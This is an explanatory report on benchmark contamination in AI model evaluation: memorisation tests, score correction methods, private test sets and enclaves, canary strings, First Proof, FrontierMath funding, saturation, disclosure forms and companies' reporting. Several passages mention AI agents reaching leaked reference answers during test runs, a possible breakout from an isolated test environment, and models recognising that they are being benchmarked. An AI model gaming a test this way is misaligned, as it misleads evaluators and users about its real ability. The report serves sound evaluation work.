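Comparing how much a model can recite from old and new benchmarks avoids much of the problem that one may be harder than the other. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each problem and counted how often they reproduced the rest exactly.

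| Benchmark | Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 100 | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, compared with 2% on LiveMathBench. Predictable endings cannot explain this, since Llama would have predicted them too. The Qwen model was almost certainly trained on many of the MATH-500 problems.

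This exposure affected research on training methods. Other researchers had reported that Qwen2.5 improved on MATH-500 even when reinforcement learning rewarded its answers at random. To test this on unseen material, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates arithmetic expressions of up to 20 steps. Training with correct rewards steadily improved performance on these expressions, while random rewards gave no reliable gain. They conclude that the random rewards mainly helped the model retrieve answers it had memorised.

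MATH-500 covers many kinds of mathematics, so the generated expressions are not a matched counterpart, and the type of problem may explain part of the contrast. Much of the apparent gain on MATH-500 also came from adapting to the chat format. The untrained model scored much higher without that format than with it.

### Correcting a contaminated score afterwards

Some researchers try to recover the true score from the old benchmark by changing how the model generates its answers. TED samples many answers and discards those closest to the model's single most likely answer, which may be memorised. LNE-blocking estimates how contaminated each question is and suppresses the likely answer accordingly. Shortcut neuron patching suppresses the parts of the network that appear to store memorised answers.

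In *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration*, Hou, Jiao and colleagues (2026) tested these methods on models for which they knew the right result. They fine-tuned a clean model, then trained a copy of it on 660 of GSM8K's 1,319 test questions. To estimate the chance of a correct answer, they sampled 50 answers to every question from each model. The table shows the results for Llama-2 in percentage points, including those for their own method, RailCap.

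| Correction | Gap in average accuracy | Average gap per question | Average gap, with difficulty levels weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.4 | 37.9 | 32.6 |
| TED | 28.6 | 35.4 | 32.5 |
| Shortcut neuron patching | 17.8 | 24.0 | 24.8 |
| LNE-blocking | 2.1 | 18.8 | 29.3 |
| RailCap | 7.9 | 16.3 | 19.1 |
| Marking every answer wrong | 21.9 | 21.9 | 49.0 |

LNE-blocking left 10.4 points of inflation on some questions and removed 8.4 points too many on others. These errors nearly cancelled, so the method looks almost perfect by average accuracy. The last row shows why the third measure, which weights each level of difficulty equally, is useful. The clean model rarely solved most of the questions, so marking every answer wrong gives a smaller gap per question than TED or shortcut neuron patching. On the third measure, marking every answer wrong is the worst option.

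Errors that cancel might not matter to someone who needs only the average, but whether they cancel probably depends on how many questions leaked and how strongly. An evaluator without a clean copy of the model cannot check this. When Hou and colleagues contaminated the models with paraphrased questions instead, LNE-blocking did worse than no correction on the third measure for all three models tested.

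Whenever the answer a model is writing rejoins the model's most likely answer, RailCap lowers the probability of the next expected token to that of the second most likely token. RailCap had the smallest error on the third measure in all six experiments, but the error was still 14 to 23 points. Sampling noise accounts for only a small part of this error, since two batches of answers from the same clean model differed by about 4 points per question.

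An evaluator with a fresh counterpart can report the score on the new problems instead of correcting the old one. In the worked example, that score is 70% ± 4.0. To compare it with older published scores, she could add the one point by which the new set seems harder, which gives 71%, but the uncertainty about the older model's gap widens the interval to ±7.4.

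## Protecting the evaluation set over time

An evaluation set that is uncontaminated today may give inflated scores next year, once copies of its problems have reached the web and a developer has trained on them. Nobody can undo that exposure, but benchmark owners can delay it by hiding the problems or the answers, mark the files so that exposure is easier to recognise later, or keep replacing the problems.

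### Keeping the problems private

Keeping the evaluation set private prevents most accidental training on the test, because developers can't collect problems that nobody has posted. It also stops other teams from tuning their prompts on the test problems. But the owner has to run every test, and outsiders can't check the problems or the answer key.

Keeping the problems private depends on everyone who handles them, including the people who write them. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports that MLCommons, an industry group, binds the suppliers of prompts for its safety benchmark AILuminate to strict non-disclosure terms. MLCommons also limits sharing of the prompts even within its own working groups, and keeps a reserve set that no model has processed.

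The first test exposes a private evaluation set, because a model has to receive a problem to answer it. A commercial model usually runs on its developer's servers or a partner's, so the evaluator sends them the full text of every question. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, contrast this with the SAT, the American college entrance exam. Students remember little of the exam afterward, while a company's logs can hold every question word for word. Withholding the answer key helps only partly, since the company's staff or its models may be able to work out the answers.

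An evaluator can ask the company that runs a model not to keep the questions. Before First Proof's first round, the organisers tested candidate questions on commercial models with the option to share data for training switched off. *First Proof* discloses that Google still kept the data for 3 days and OpenAI for 30. By the organisers' reading of the terms, OpenAI could keep chats for longer once it had removed the link to the user, and Google could keep chats that its staff had reviewed for up to three years. Some services offer zero data retention, a promise to store nothing after the model has replied, but the evaluator can't verify that the company keeps the promise.

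Models with published weights avoid the problem, because the evaluator can run them on her own computers. For closed models, Trask and colleagues propose a secure enclave, a protected part of a processor that encrypts everything in its memory so that even the machine's operator can't read it. The procedure is:

1. One party rents a machine with an enclave and starts the agreed software on it.
2. The enclave issues a signed hash of that software, which both parties check.
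3. The developer uploads the model and the evaluator uploads the problems, both in encrypted form.
4. Each party reviews the other's code. Either may black out secret passages, but those passages can call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
5. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the test and releases the results to whoever the parties have chosen.

In August, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced the first double-blind test of a proprietary model. The Singapore AI Safety Institute tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model, with private prompts, and the non-profit AVERI tested it with prompts from the AILuminate reserve.

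The pilot still required trust in Google. An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud provider and the chip maker don't work together against them, but Google was both the cloud provider and the model's owner. Its services also signed and checked the report on what software was running. The engineers could not rebuild the model from open-source parts alone, so nobody outside Google could inspect all of its code, a limitation that AVERI accepted. The encryption slows the computation by less than 5%. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review took far more effort. Most of these researchers work for Google or for OpenMined, which makes the software.

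### Protecting files that anyone can download

Encrypting the answers, or the whole file, keeps web crawlers from collecting readable text. If the owner keeps the key private, as First Proof did for its first round, the protection is strong but temporary, because people eventually need the answers to mark their results. If the owner publishes the key next to the file, anyone can use the benchmark, but the protection ends as soon as one user posts a readable copy. An agent that has web access during the test could also use the published key to decrypt the file.

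A canary string, the random text that marks benchmark files, takes even less effort to add, but it works only if developers choose to filter out the files that contain it. It also fails when someone copies a question into a forum post without the string. If a model can complete the string from its first few characters, it has almost certainly trained on text containing it. That text may have been the benchmark or only a web page about canary strings, so the owner still has to check whether the model trained on the problems.

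A licence can forbid reposting the problems or training on them. It gives the owner grounds to ask a website to remove a copy, but it doesn't stop anonymous posters, and the owner may never find out that a developer ignored it. Contracts with named recipients are easier to enforce.

Planted marks can later reveal that a model was trained on the evaluation set, though they don't prevent it. Before publication, the owner writes two equally good wordings of each problem, publishes one chosen by a coin toss, and keeps the other secret. A model that has never seen the file should assign the published wording a higher probability for about half the problems. With 500 problems, a higher probability for the published wording in 269 or more would be significant at the 5% level. Because the choice was random, the secret wordings are a set of unseen texts that differ from the published ones only by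 chance, which most of the detectors described earlier lack. Paraphrasing the problems removes the mark.

For a model that returns only replies, the owner can add a few questions that have no right answer and pick the "correct" option for each at random. With ten options per question, a clean model will match one in ten on average, and the chance that it matches four or more out of eight is about 0.5%.

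However, a test with only a few planted questions will usually miss real exposure. In Singh's LeakScale experiment, models recalled at most 14% of such arbitrary answers. A model that recalled 10% of the planted answers and guessed the rest would match at least four of eight only about 5% of the time. The owner would need about 85 planted questions for an 80% chance of detecting that level of recall at the 5% significance level. Those questions must not count towards the score.

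### Replacing the problems

Templates like those of GSM-Symbolic can produce a new test for every run. They suit arithmetic and simple coding far better than research mathematics or medical judgment, because a program also has to calculate the right answer to each new question. A model can still learn the method behind each template.

Other benchmarks regularly add new questions. LiveBench, for example, bases its questions on recent competitions, papers and news, and retires older ones. If such a benchmark replaced the oldest sixth of its questions every month, no question would stay in use for more than six months. Replacing questions limits exposure to individual questions but not to the benchmark's style, and someone has to keep writing and checking new ones. Scores from different months are also hard to compare if the difficulty changes.

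Keeping part of the set fixed makes it easier to compare results over time. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of how AI systems report the news that aims to keep 65% of its prompts and refresh the rest. The fixed part becomes more exposed with every run, and a widening gap between scores on the two parts would be a warning sign of contamination. This check is imprecise, since with 260 fixed and 140 new problems and scores around 65%, the gap has a margin of error of about ten points either way.

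A benchmark made of unsolved problems has no answers to leak until someone solves them. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* uses 68 questions posed by Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems (3%) with a budget of $300 per problem.

A score that low does little to distinguish weaker models from one another. A computer also has to be able to check the solutions, which excludes many good questions. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* makes computer-checkable solutions a condition for a related collection of open problems. An "open" problem may also already have a solution in a forgotten paper.

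Each problem loses this protection when someone publishes a solution. Epoch AI, the research group that runs the Erdős benchmark, lists 17 problems as solved since the set was fixed. As of October 29, 2026, none of the models it had tested had a published knowledge cutoff later than June, which was before the earliest of those solutions. The next generation of models will probably have trained on some of the solutions, and an agent with web access can already look them up. The benchmark's owners therefore have to keep comparing each solution's date with each new model's cutoff.

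### How First Proof changed its rules

First Proof combines several of these measures, and its organisers have revised them based on experience. The ten questions in the first round, in February 2026, came from the organisers' own research. Anyone could try them for about a week before the organisers released the encrypted answers.

Encryption kept the answers secret but did not show how people had used the models. The Harvard Mathematics Department reports that AI systems together solved at least six of the ten problems, and that it was sometimes hard to tell how much the AI had done alone and how much mathematicians had guided it. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes attempts by an internal model that outsiders could not test.

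For the second round, in June 2026, the organisers ran the tests themselves and accepted only publicly available models or harnesses built on them. Contributors agreed not to discuss their problems with any AI system except under zero data retention. They also agreed not to work or consult for AI companies from March to September, which removed an obvious route for leaks and a conflict of interest. The public had a separate set of problems, so open participation no longer used up the benchmark.

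These rules had drawbacks. The ban on consulting probably excluded some mathematicians who know the models well. The organisers also screened candidate problems on several models, but had to leave out GPT-5.5 Pro because it was not available with zero data retention. When they properly tested it a month later, it solved some of the problems that the screening models had failed to solve.

First Proof publishes everything, including the systems' logs, a few days after each test, so the problems need to stay private for only a few months. Publishing everything gives outsiders what they need to check the results, but the organisers have to find ten new unpublished theorems for every round, and about 30 experts to mark the answers.

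A new problem can still closely resemble a published one. One contributor wrote a problem by adapting his own published theorem on paper Möbius bands to a different kind of map. Abouzaid and colleagues report that three of the four systems solved it, all by translating the published proof. Several of the solutions reused the earlier paper's terms and even its labels without citing it. In Angulo and colleagues' taxonomy, this is derivative contamination if the score is meant to measure original thinking. It is not a flaw when the aim is to test whether a system can find and adapt known proofs, which is a large part of research.

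For the third round, the organisers raised the page limit for proofs from eight to 12 and gave negative marks for wrong answers to discourage bluffing. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists five entrants, including a harness from Anthropic and one built on Kimi K3, an open-weight model. The project published the results on October 14. Each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system, if one ignores faults in citation and exposition (First Proof, 2026). ProofCouncil solved nine problems at a cost of $1,888, while GPT-6 Astra solved seven for $36. Every submission from the Kimi system contained major errors.

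First Proof counts this as two more problems than in June for both ProofCouncil and the OpenAI model. The comparison is rough because the problems, the length limit and the marking all changed. The June figure is also uncertain, because Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* gave the best result as "six or seven". Every problem was solved by at least one entrant, so the next round, planned for January 2027, will need harder problems to separate the best systems.

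### The effect of discarding solved problems

Discarding problems that current models solve makes a benchmark last longer, but it changes what the score means. Suppose models A and B each solve 40 of 100 candidate problems, with 28 in common, and the builders discard the 40 that A solved. On the remaining 60, B solves 12, or 20%, and A solves none if it gives the same answers again. B now appears far ahead of A, although each solved 40% of the full set, and both scores are well below that figure.

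First Proof's screening was milder than this. For the first round, the organisers tried about 20 questions to find the limits of what models could do, but they didn't list failure by the models among their published criteria. For the second, they discarded two problems, one because a model immediately reduced it to a known result and the other because a model found a reference that made it easy. Removing such problems mainly guards against answers that already exist in the literature. Still, the screening models had solved none of the ten remaining problems, and contributors had looked for problems that needed an unusual idea. A score of seven out of ten therefore doesn't mean that a system can prove 70% of the lemmas that come up in research. The screening may also put a system built on one of the screening models at a small disadvantage.

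### What OpenAI could see of FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred difficult mathematics problems with short, checkable answers, almost all of them private. Epoch AI announced it in November 2024 without mentioning that OpenAI had paid for it. The contract required OpenAI's permission to disclose the funding, and Epoch AI received it only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported the model's FrontierMath score. Many of the mathematicians who had written problems did not know who the sponsor was.

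After criticism, Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* set out the terms of its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to them and their solutions, except for a holdout set. Epoch AI could test any model on the problems and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. Epoch AI was still preparing the 50-problem holdout set, for which OpenAI would receive the problem statements but not the solutions.

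In the comments on *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Epoch AI said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material. A commenter urged Epoch AI to get this in writing. OpenAI staff denied that they had used the problems to guide the development of o3. Outsiders could not check either statement. A company can also gain from a benchmark without training on it, for example by choosing the model version that scores best.

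The holdout set allows a partial check. A model that has benefited from the solutions should do better on the other problems than on the 50 held-out ones. But with a score of around 40%, the difference between the two groups has a margin of error of about 15 points, so only a large advantage would be visible. OpenAI could also ask its own mathematicians to solve the 50 problems once it had the statements.

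Epoch AI promised to tell all future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose such agreements publicly from the start. The benchmark's page now says that OpenAI funded it and has exclusive access to part of it. The notice doesn't remove OpenAI's advantage, but readers can take it into account when they compare OpenAI's score with a rival's.

### Whether private benchmarks last longer

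In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined how quickly 60 text benchmarks become saturated, meaning that they can no longer separate the best models. For each benchmark they took the gap between the best and fifth-best scores and divided it by the standard error of that gap to get R. Their saturation index is

S = exp(−R²),

which is 1 when the top five models are level and close to 0 when they are clearly apart. On this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high saturation (0.7 or more). Private benchmarks were about as saturated as public ones, and Akhtar and colleagues advise builders not to rely on private test sets alone.

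The evidence for that comparison is weak, because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If two of the four had been saturated, the 95% interval for the share of all private benchmarks that are saturated would run from 15% to 85%. Private sets could therefore last a much longer or much shorter time than public ones without the difference showing up in the study.

The index also depends on how test size is counted. To keep very large benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues treated a test of n problems as if it had only √n. On a 400-problem benchmark where the best model scores 85% and the fifth-best scores 75%, this gives an index of 0.53, which counts as moderate saturation. With the ordinary standard error, the index would be practically zero. When they used the ordinary standard error, the benchmarks ranked in a similar order, but only 18% stayed in the same saturation category.

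Saturation is different from contamination. If five models learn to solve 95% of a private set without contamination, the set is saturated but their scores are sound. Contamination can make a benchmark look less saturated by lifting one model's score above the others. The study is therefore some evidence that secrecy alone won't keep a benchmark useful as models improve, but it doesn't test whether secrecy prevents inflated scores. To test that, a builder could split one pool of problems at random, publish half, and compare the same models on both halves a year or two later. With 250 problems in each half and scores around 70%, the comparison would reveal inflation of more than about eight percentage points.

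Test size and age were most consistently linked to saturation in the study. Larger test sets separated the top models better, and older benchmarks tended to be more saturated, although the age trend was not statistically significant by itself. Expert-written benchmarks were also less saturated than others of similar age, while template-based ones did no better than the rest. Akhtar and colleagues recommend refreshing hidden subsets regularly and deciding in advance when to revise or retire a benchmark.

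### Secrecy and outside scrutiny

Readers have to trust the owner of a private benchmark. Truong and colleagues point out that some owners also sell access or advice to the companies they rank, and could shape the test to suit their clients. They propose keeping the benchmark's content (the questions, answer key and scoring rules) private. They would make its design public, meaning the account of what the benchmark should measure and the evidence that it does.

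The SAT's owner keeps the live questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well the scores predict university grades. Goldfarb and colleagues follow a similar policy for their news benchmark, publishing the marking standards but not the prompts, so that companies can't optimise for them. Truong and colleagues draw on economic theory, in which hiding part of a test can push people to improve in everything the test covers instead of only the parts they know will count. They acknowledge that openness can be better when people respond to a known test by improving their actual ability.

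Publishing FrontierMath's design would not have exposed the errors in its problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes the June update, which corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. Experts had vetted the problems, but outsiders could read only a dozen of them. A company with access to the solutions could also have noticed wrong answers in the key, while its rivals would have lost points on those problems.

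Open access doesn't guarantee sound problems either, as the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified showed, but it did let outsiders audit SWE-Bench Pro as soon as OpenAI recommended it. For a private set, the nearest equivalent is to let independent reviewers read all the problems under a non-disclosure agreement and publish the error rate they find. The owner can also publish each batch of problems when it retires them, so that the first scores can still be corrected if outsiders find faults.

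## Reporting a score and judging a reported one

Most people who use a benchmark score did not see the test, so they can judge contamination only from what the evaluator reports, including details that may seem too routine to mention. Suppose an evaluator had 500 unrelated problems, and the model solved 240 of the 400 in the evaluation set, or 60%. Her report could include the following.

| Subject | Entry |
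|---|---|
| Division of the problems | 100 drawn at random for calibration, 400 kept for evaluation |
| Choices | Prompt, answer parser and token limit chosen on the calibration set; nothing chosen on the evaluation set |
| Variants and looks | 14 prompts tried on the calibration set; one run on the evaluation set |
| Harness and budget | Name and public version of the harness; a Python interpreter; 8,000 tokens and one attempt per problem |
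| Overlap with training data | Data not public; a likelihood test found no exposure but would probably have missed fewer than 140 exposed problems |
| Access during the run | No network; test environment searched for reference answers |
| Transcript review | Two models reviewed all 240 passes and a person read the nine they flagged; none used a leaked answer |
| Unknown | Whether the developer trained the model on similar problems |

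She should also publish the result for each problem, so that readers can compare two models problem by problem and rescore both if some problems turn out to be faulty. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, points out that OpenAI published its findings about broken tasks in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro without labels for the individual tasks, so other people can't exclude those tasks and recalculate old scores.

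### A form with four fields

Angulo and colleagues designed a disclosure form to accompany each published score. It has four fields:

- Strata: the score for each subgroup of problems, with the number of problems and an interval.
- Elicitation budget: the harness and its version, the budget, the number of attempts and how the evaluator combined them.
- Contamination controls: a status for each of the five types in their taxonomy, which is "controlled", "not controlled", "unknown" or "not applicable".
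- Regeneration: whether the benchmark's owner has published a procedure for making new problems, or only a fixed set.

An evaluator who enters "unknown" should say whether she couldn't find out, didn't check, or knows but can't disclose the answer. An outsider usually can't find out whether a closed model trained on the problems, but she has the transcripts of her own runs, so "unknown" for run-time leakage usually means that she didn't check.

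The evaluator can mark run-time leakage "controlled" only if she controlled every route that existed, including files in the environment, the web and a breakout from isolation. For a breakout, she needs evidence from monitoring outside the environment. The form's designers give an example based on a clinical genomics benchmark, in which the network was off and someone had reviewed the transcripts, but nobody had monitored the boundary. The record marks run-time leakage as "controlled". The software that checks the forms flags this entry, and under the rule it becomes "unknown".

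Outsiders cannot verify a completed form, and Angulo and colleagues acknowledge that a careless evaluator can write "controlled" in five places without evidence. The form also has no field for design contamination, so an evaluator should add the first three rows of the table above.

### What 38 documents disclosed

To see how much of this information evaluators already publish, Angulo and colleagues had two outside coders examine 12 system cards (the reports that companies publish with new models), 19 benchmark papers and seven third-party reports. The coders looked only at the first capability score in each document's main text. They marked each item as fully reported, partly reported, absent or not applicable, and one of the paper's authors settled disagreements.

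| Item | Fully reported | At least mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Scores by stratum | 39% | 58% |
| Elicitation budget | 13% | 92% |
| Direct contamination | 5% | 21% |
| Derivative contamination | 0% | 11% |
| Temporal contamination | 8% | 16% |
| Distributional contamination | 8% | 11% |
| Acquired contamination | 5% | 38% |
| Regeneration | 11% | 50% |

No document addressed all five types of contamination. Of the 21 documents where the model could reach information outside its weights, one (5%) addressed acquired contamination.

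The two coders often disagreed. Angulo and colleagues measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed share of matching codes and p_e is the share expected by chance. If two coders each mark 90% of documents "absent" at random, they will agree on 82% of them (0.9² + 0.1²), so an observed agreement of 82% gives a kappa of zero. In the audit, which used a version that gives partial credit for near matches, kappa ranged from 0.00 to 0.35 across the eight items. When one coder marked five documents a second time, the kappa between the two attempts was 0.84.

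Some of the low kappa values are harmless. The coders gave the same code for derivative contamination in 79% of documents, but kappa was zero because almost every code was "absent". Rarity does not explain the disagreement on acquired contamination or on strata, where the coders agreed in only 45% of documents. Ten of the 18 remaining disagreements about acquired contamination were about whether the item applied.

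These disagreements make some percentages unreliable. Depending on which coder was right about the disputed cases, between 14% and 51% of documents fully reported strata, and between 0% and 45% fully reported controls on acquired contamination. The figure for elicitation depends partly on 11 documents that one coder thought identified the harness well enough and the other didn't. The author counted all 11 as partial reports. The finding that no document covered all five types is much more reliable, because no document would have a full report on derivative contamination even if the disputes were resolved differently.

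The audit is also limited because it looked only at the first score in each document. None of the 12 system cards fully reported any item for that score, but a card can contain dozens of scores and discuss contamination for a later one. A reader can learn from the results how well these documents support their first score, but little about the best evidence they contain.

### Other reporting standards

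Angulo and colleagues compare their form with several other proposals. STREAM, a 2025 standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, covers prompts, sampling, tools, harnesses and computing limits in more detail than theirs. It also has criteria for confidence intervals and the number of runs, but none for contamination. Evaluation Cards, a 2026 format based on 52 papers and ten interviews, has one line for contamination, which the evaluator fills in before the run. The Contamination Transparency Card describes a benchmark's overlap with training data when its builders release it.

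The 2024 paper *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, which recounts GPT-4's results on old and new Codeforces problems, instead puts the duty on the companies that hold the training data.

| Proposal | Subject of the record | Contamination in training | Leakage during the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM | A score | Not covered | Tool access only |
| Evaluation Cards | A score | One line | Not covered |
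| Contamination Transparency Card | A benchmark | Four degrees of overlap | Not covered |
| Train-test overlap reports | A model and a test set | Measured overlap | Not covered |
| Angulo and colleagues' form | A score | Four types | One type, with three routes |

These records work best together, with STREAM used for the harness and the form for contamination. For most closed models, an evaluator will have to write "unknown" for direct contamination unless the developer reports the overlap. A useful overlap report should give the score on the clean problems and the matching method, because a search for shared 13-word runs misses nearly all paraphrases.

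Ganhotra proposes that every leaderboard have an audit trail that includes the results of manual reviews, requirements that the tests impose but the tasks don't mention, checks for leakage, and a second score on any cleaner subset. He would apply the same standard to companies' internal benchmarks. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5, for example, reported 73.1% on an internal coding benchmark, compared with 68.5% for GPT-5.4, without describing what the benchmark contained. If the models disagreed on a fifth of the tasks, the margin of error on that 4.6-point lead would be about 9 points with 100 tasks and about 3 with 1,000. A reader who doesn't know the number of tasks can't tell whether the lead is more than chance.

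### What the companies' reports contain

Recent system cards and launch posts cover contamination more than the audit suggests, although the detail varies by benchmark. Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview has a section on it. According to *Section 6*, an unofficial summary of the card's capabilities chapter, Anthropic examined three benchmarks closely and omitted its results on one of them, MMMU-Pro, because it could not resolve its concerns about contamination. A companion page to that summary describes how a Claude model compared each SWE-bench solution with the reference fix and rated how likely the solution was to be memorised. The results held up at every threshold for filtering out suspect solutions.

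This check is useful but imprecise. Two programmers may independently write the same two-line fix, and a model that remembers a fix can write it differently. A filter based on similarity to the reference also tends to remove correct solutions, which lowers the score of even an uncontaminated model. The comparison is therefore more informative when Anthropic applies the same filter to several models.

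Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 includes the blocklist used for Humanity's Last Exam, which lets readers look for gaps in it. The card also says that figures for other companies' models generally come from those companies or from public leaderboards, so a lead over a rival may partly reflect a different harness.

Some developers publish a score they distrust and add a warning. Ganhotra cites the GPT-5.5 launch, where OpenAI put an asterisk on the model's SWE-Bench Pro score and mentioned evidence of memorisation. OpenAI went further with GPT-6 Astra, which scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. Citing "contamination concerns", the company built a new set from 20 vulnerabilities disclosed more recently in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine.

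Astra's score fell from 100% to 39% on the rebuilt benchmark, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. With 20 problems, the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 21% to 60%, so chance cannot explain the drop. The newer vulnerabilities may be harder to exploit, so the drop alone doesn't show how much contamination raised the first score. Astra also showed real ability in the test by finding and using two undisclosed vulnerabilities. Publishing both results gave readers far more information than a footnote on the 100% score would have.

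OpenAI's reporting of other Astra scores was weaker. Fortune (2026) reported that the launch post described its scores as "the maximum at any effort", where effort sets how long the model reasons. If five settings each had a true accuracy of 60% and their errors had a correlation of 0.7, choosing the best score would add about 1.4 points on 500 problems and 7 points on 20. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers, told Fortune that the system card did not always explain the tests properly. In remarks quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, they said the card did not give the number of items in an internal hallucination test.

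The harness can matter much more than the effort setting. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzles, OpenAI reported 99.9% for Astra, while the benchmark's operators measured about 63%, according to noze. Both numbers may be correct, but a reader who sees only one may credit the model with what its harness contributed.

OpenAI updated its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication, according to the card's change log, to specify which alignment tests it had built after training. The training data could not have contained those tests.

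In its announcement of the double-blind test of a Gemini model, Google DeepMind (2026) wrote that the results of a contaminated test "can only be trusted to an extent". When the company reports individual scores, it puts much of the detail in separate documents. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), for example, directs readers to another page for the methods.

Google DeepMind's *Model Evaluation* page for Gemini 3 Deep Think specifies one attempt per problem and default sampling settings, unless otherwise noted. On smaller benchmarks, Google averaged several trials, which avoids the bias from reporting only the best run. Most of the rival models' scores came from those models' developers, as in Anthropic's card.

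According to Kili Technology, Google reported filtering benchmark problems out of the training data for its open model Gemma 4 but did not explain how. Under the audit's rules, an assurance without a method counts as only a partial report on direct contamination. Kili Technology argues that the model's improvement on the 2026 AIME contest can't be contamination, because pretraining used data only up to January 2025. That cutoff means the contest problems were not in the pretraining data, but later training stages may have used newer data, and training on older AIME problems could also have helped.

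Benchmark operators can fill some of these gaps by publishing their own transcript reviews. On 50 tasks from Senior SWE-Bench, Snorkel AI (2026) found signs of the model recognising the test as a benchmark in 49% of attempts by Claude Fable 5, 16.7% by Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0% by GPT-5.5. These signs often appeared when the agent was looking for an existing solution, though recognising a benchmark is not itself contamination. A reviewer with limited time could read the transcripts with these signs first.

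### Grok 4.5 and CursorBench

In July 2026, SpaceXAI launched Grok 4.5, its first model since acquiring the coding company Cursor, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Cursor helped train the model and runs its own coding benchmark, CursorBench. In a footnote to *Introducing Grok 4.5*, Cursor disclosed that the training data had accidentally included an earlier snapshot of its codebase. It said this gave Grok 4.5 an advantage on CursorBench, though the exact effect was unclear. Cursor had removed the snapshot from the data for future models, and left out the CursorBench score while it worked on a larger update to the benchmark.

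Cursor appears to have shown the score at first. Another of its launch pages, *Grok 4.5 vorgestellt*, has a caption that lists CursorBench among the results, and Handy AI's *Model Drop* reports that Cursor removed CursorBench from the launch materials after disclosing the leak.

There are good reasons to publish a score on a leaked benchmark with a warning. Readers can decide how much to discount it, and a company can't use the leak as an excuse to hide a poor result. A low score would also be informative, because exposure to the test questions rarely makes a model worse.

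The warning on CursorBench gave readers no way to correct the score. They could have calculated a range if a fifth of the tasks had been exposed and the rest unaffected. If every task came from the exposed code, the true score could be anywhere between zero and the reported one. People also copy charts without their footnotes, and a chart that ranks an exposed model among unexposed ones will mislead many readers.

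Cursor was therefore right to disclose the leak and remove the score from its comparison. It could also have reported a separate score for tasks based on fixes its engineers wrote after the snapshot was taken. That score would have been more trustworthy because the snapshot could not have contained those fixes. It could still have been too high, because the model would have been trained on the surrounding code.

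A withdrawn score also needs a follow-up. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* reports 46.3% for that model on CursorBench 4.0, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 51.8% and ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol at 41.7%, but does not mention the earlier leak. The old snapshot is less likely to matter with a new benchmark version and a new base model, and the benchmark owner's model did not come first, but Cursor should have confirmed that the new tasks did not depend on the exposed code.

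### Judging a claim of 82%

Suppose a company announces that its new model scores 82% on a public benchmark, 10 points above its previous model. A buyer wants to know how much better the new model will be on problems it has not seen. She can ask these questions in order, using the company's report and, where possible, tests by other people. The margins apply if the two models get different results on a fifth of the problems.

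| Question | Answer in this example | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| How many problems were there, and did both models face the same ones? | 500, the same for both | A lead of 10 ± 3.8 points |
| Did both models have the same harness and budget? | No; the old model scores 76% in the new harness | A lead of 6 ± 3.9 points |
| Did the company choose anything using the scored problems? | It reported the best of five effort settings for the new model only | About 1 point of the lead is probably luck |
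| Could the models reach the answers during the run? | Yes; ten of the new model's passes used a leaked answer, and six of the ten passed again after a repair | The new score falls to 81.2% |
| Did the new model train on the problems? | Unknown; they were public for two years before its cutoff | The remaining lead of about 4 points may still be inflated |
| How do both models do on a fresh counterpart? | 74% for the new model and 71% for the old one, on 500 problems | A lead of 3 ± 3.9 points |

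Other answers could have settled the question sooner. If the test had contained only 50 problems, the original lead would have had a margin of error of about 12 points, so it could easily have been chance. If the company had not said which harness the old model used, the buyer could not have known how much of the 10 points came from the model.

Saying nothing about the network or the test environment would also have been a serious gap. In SWE-Bench-Pro, access to the project history raised one model's score by 14 points, more than the whole lead claimed here. A statement that reviewers had read the transcripts and found no leaks, with an explanation of how they looked, would have removed most of this concern.

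Companies rarely say clearly whether a model was trained on the test problems. A statement that the company "decontaminated" its data is little help without a description of the method. A negative result from an outside detector helps only if the test could have found a realistic amount of exposure. A company could provide better evidence by searching its own training data. If it reported that 100 of the 500 problems were in the data, and that the model solved 90 of those and 320 of the others, the score on the clean problems would be 80%. The buyer would then need the old model's score on the same 400 problems to recalculate the lead.

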